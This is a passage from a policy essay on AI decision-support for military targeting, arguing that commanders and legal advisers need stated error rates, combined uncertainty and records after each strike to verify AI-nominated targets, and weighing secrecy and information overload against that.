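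Commanders often approve targets as a list, and an accuracy rate that sounds safe for one target can mean many mistakes across the list. If 200 nominations each have a measured 95% chance of being correct, about ten are probably wrong. The report should state the expected number of errors, because a commander who reads "about ten of these are probably civilians" is more likely to ask what else the staff could check.

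Deployers should also report the combined uncertainty. If staff are 95% sure that a man is a fighter and 90% sure that they have found the right house, and the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are right is about 86%. Zhou and Greipl warn that one system's error can cascade when other systems build on its output, so a commander who sees only the last figure may badly underestimate the risk.

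Besides the numbers, the commander needs to know whether AI produced any of the findings, which checks the staff left out, and why. Reports to senior Israeli leaders reportedly didn't say whether findings came from AI. On Sari's reading of NATO doctrine, a commander who approves targets takes responsibility for whether they were adequately verified. He can't properly take that responsibility if he has only a list of names and scores.

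Legal advisers should receive this information while staff are still developing the target, when NATO doctrine already provides for consultation between them. They also need to know how the testers defined a correct nomination, since affiliation with an armed group does not by itself make someone targetable. Sari cites a warning that staff can sometimes formally identify a target from a single source that does not show whether the target is lawful. An adviser should therefore ask which fact makes the target lawful, which source supports that fact, and when someone last confirmed it. If the file lacks the answers, the adviser should be able to send it back.

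### Reporting after a strike

After a strike, the force should keep the nomination exactly as the reviewer saw it, with the software version, the score, the sources and their dates, any warnings, and how long the review took. Without this record, investigators cannot tell whether the software failed to show a warning or an officer dismissed it.

People who did not approve the target should then assess the result of the attack, using sources the software did not have. Their findings should go into the calibration record, along with a sample of rejected nominations, so that the force also learns about people it did not attack.

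The record also needs a category for unresolved cases. Suppose assessors confirm that 60 of 100 strikes hit a lawful target, find that 10 did not, and cannot determine the other 30. The true success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and the force should publish that range. Leaving out the unresolved cases would give a rate of 86%, and counting them all as successes would give 90%.

If assessors find an error that may recur, they should immediately warn every unit that uses the same software or database, without waiting for the full investigation to end. The warning can be as short as "Check the date of the last image for every building in this database", which would not reveal who made a mistake or prejudge any prosecution.

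### Secrecy and information overload

Armed forces have reasons for secrecy. If an enemy learns that decision-support software looks for people who change phones often, or that it does badly in snow, its fighters can keep their phones or move when it snows. A force should not publish the features or thresholds its software uses, or any weaknesses that an enemy could still exploit.

The need for secrecy is no reason to withhold information about uncertainty from the force's own commanders and lawyers, who already handle more sensitive material. Outside the force, legislators and inspectors with security clearance can see the full record. The public can have delayed totals, such as how many nominations staff reviewed, how many they rejected, and how many strikes assessors found to be mistaken or could not resolve. An enemy would learn little from knowing that a system was overconfident by 12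 points last year. Keeping every error rate secret mainly prevents outsiders from finding out whether the checks work.

Overload is the more difficult objection, because the experiments on explanations suggest that people do not decide better just because they have more to read. Staff may also see the same warnings so often that they stop noticing them, which is a greater danger than the time spent reading. If the labels on each nomination take 30 seconds to read, 240 nominations a day would take up two of the 120 hours that ten analysts have between them.

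The screen should therefore first show whatever counts against the nomination, such as old data or a conflicting report, with the rest available in one click. For the most serious problems, the system should hold the nomination instead of adding another warning. If this puts half the list on hold, half the nominations lack the evidence the force requires, and the force should reduce the number of nominations or find more people to check them.
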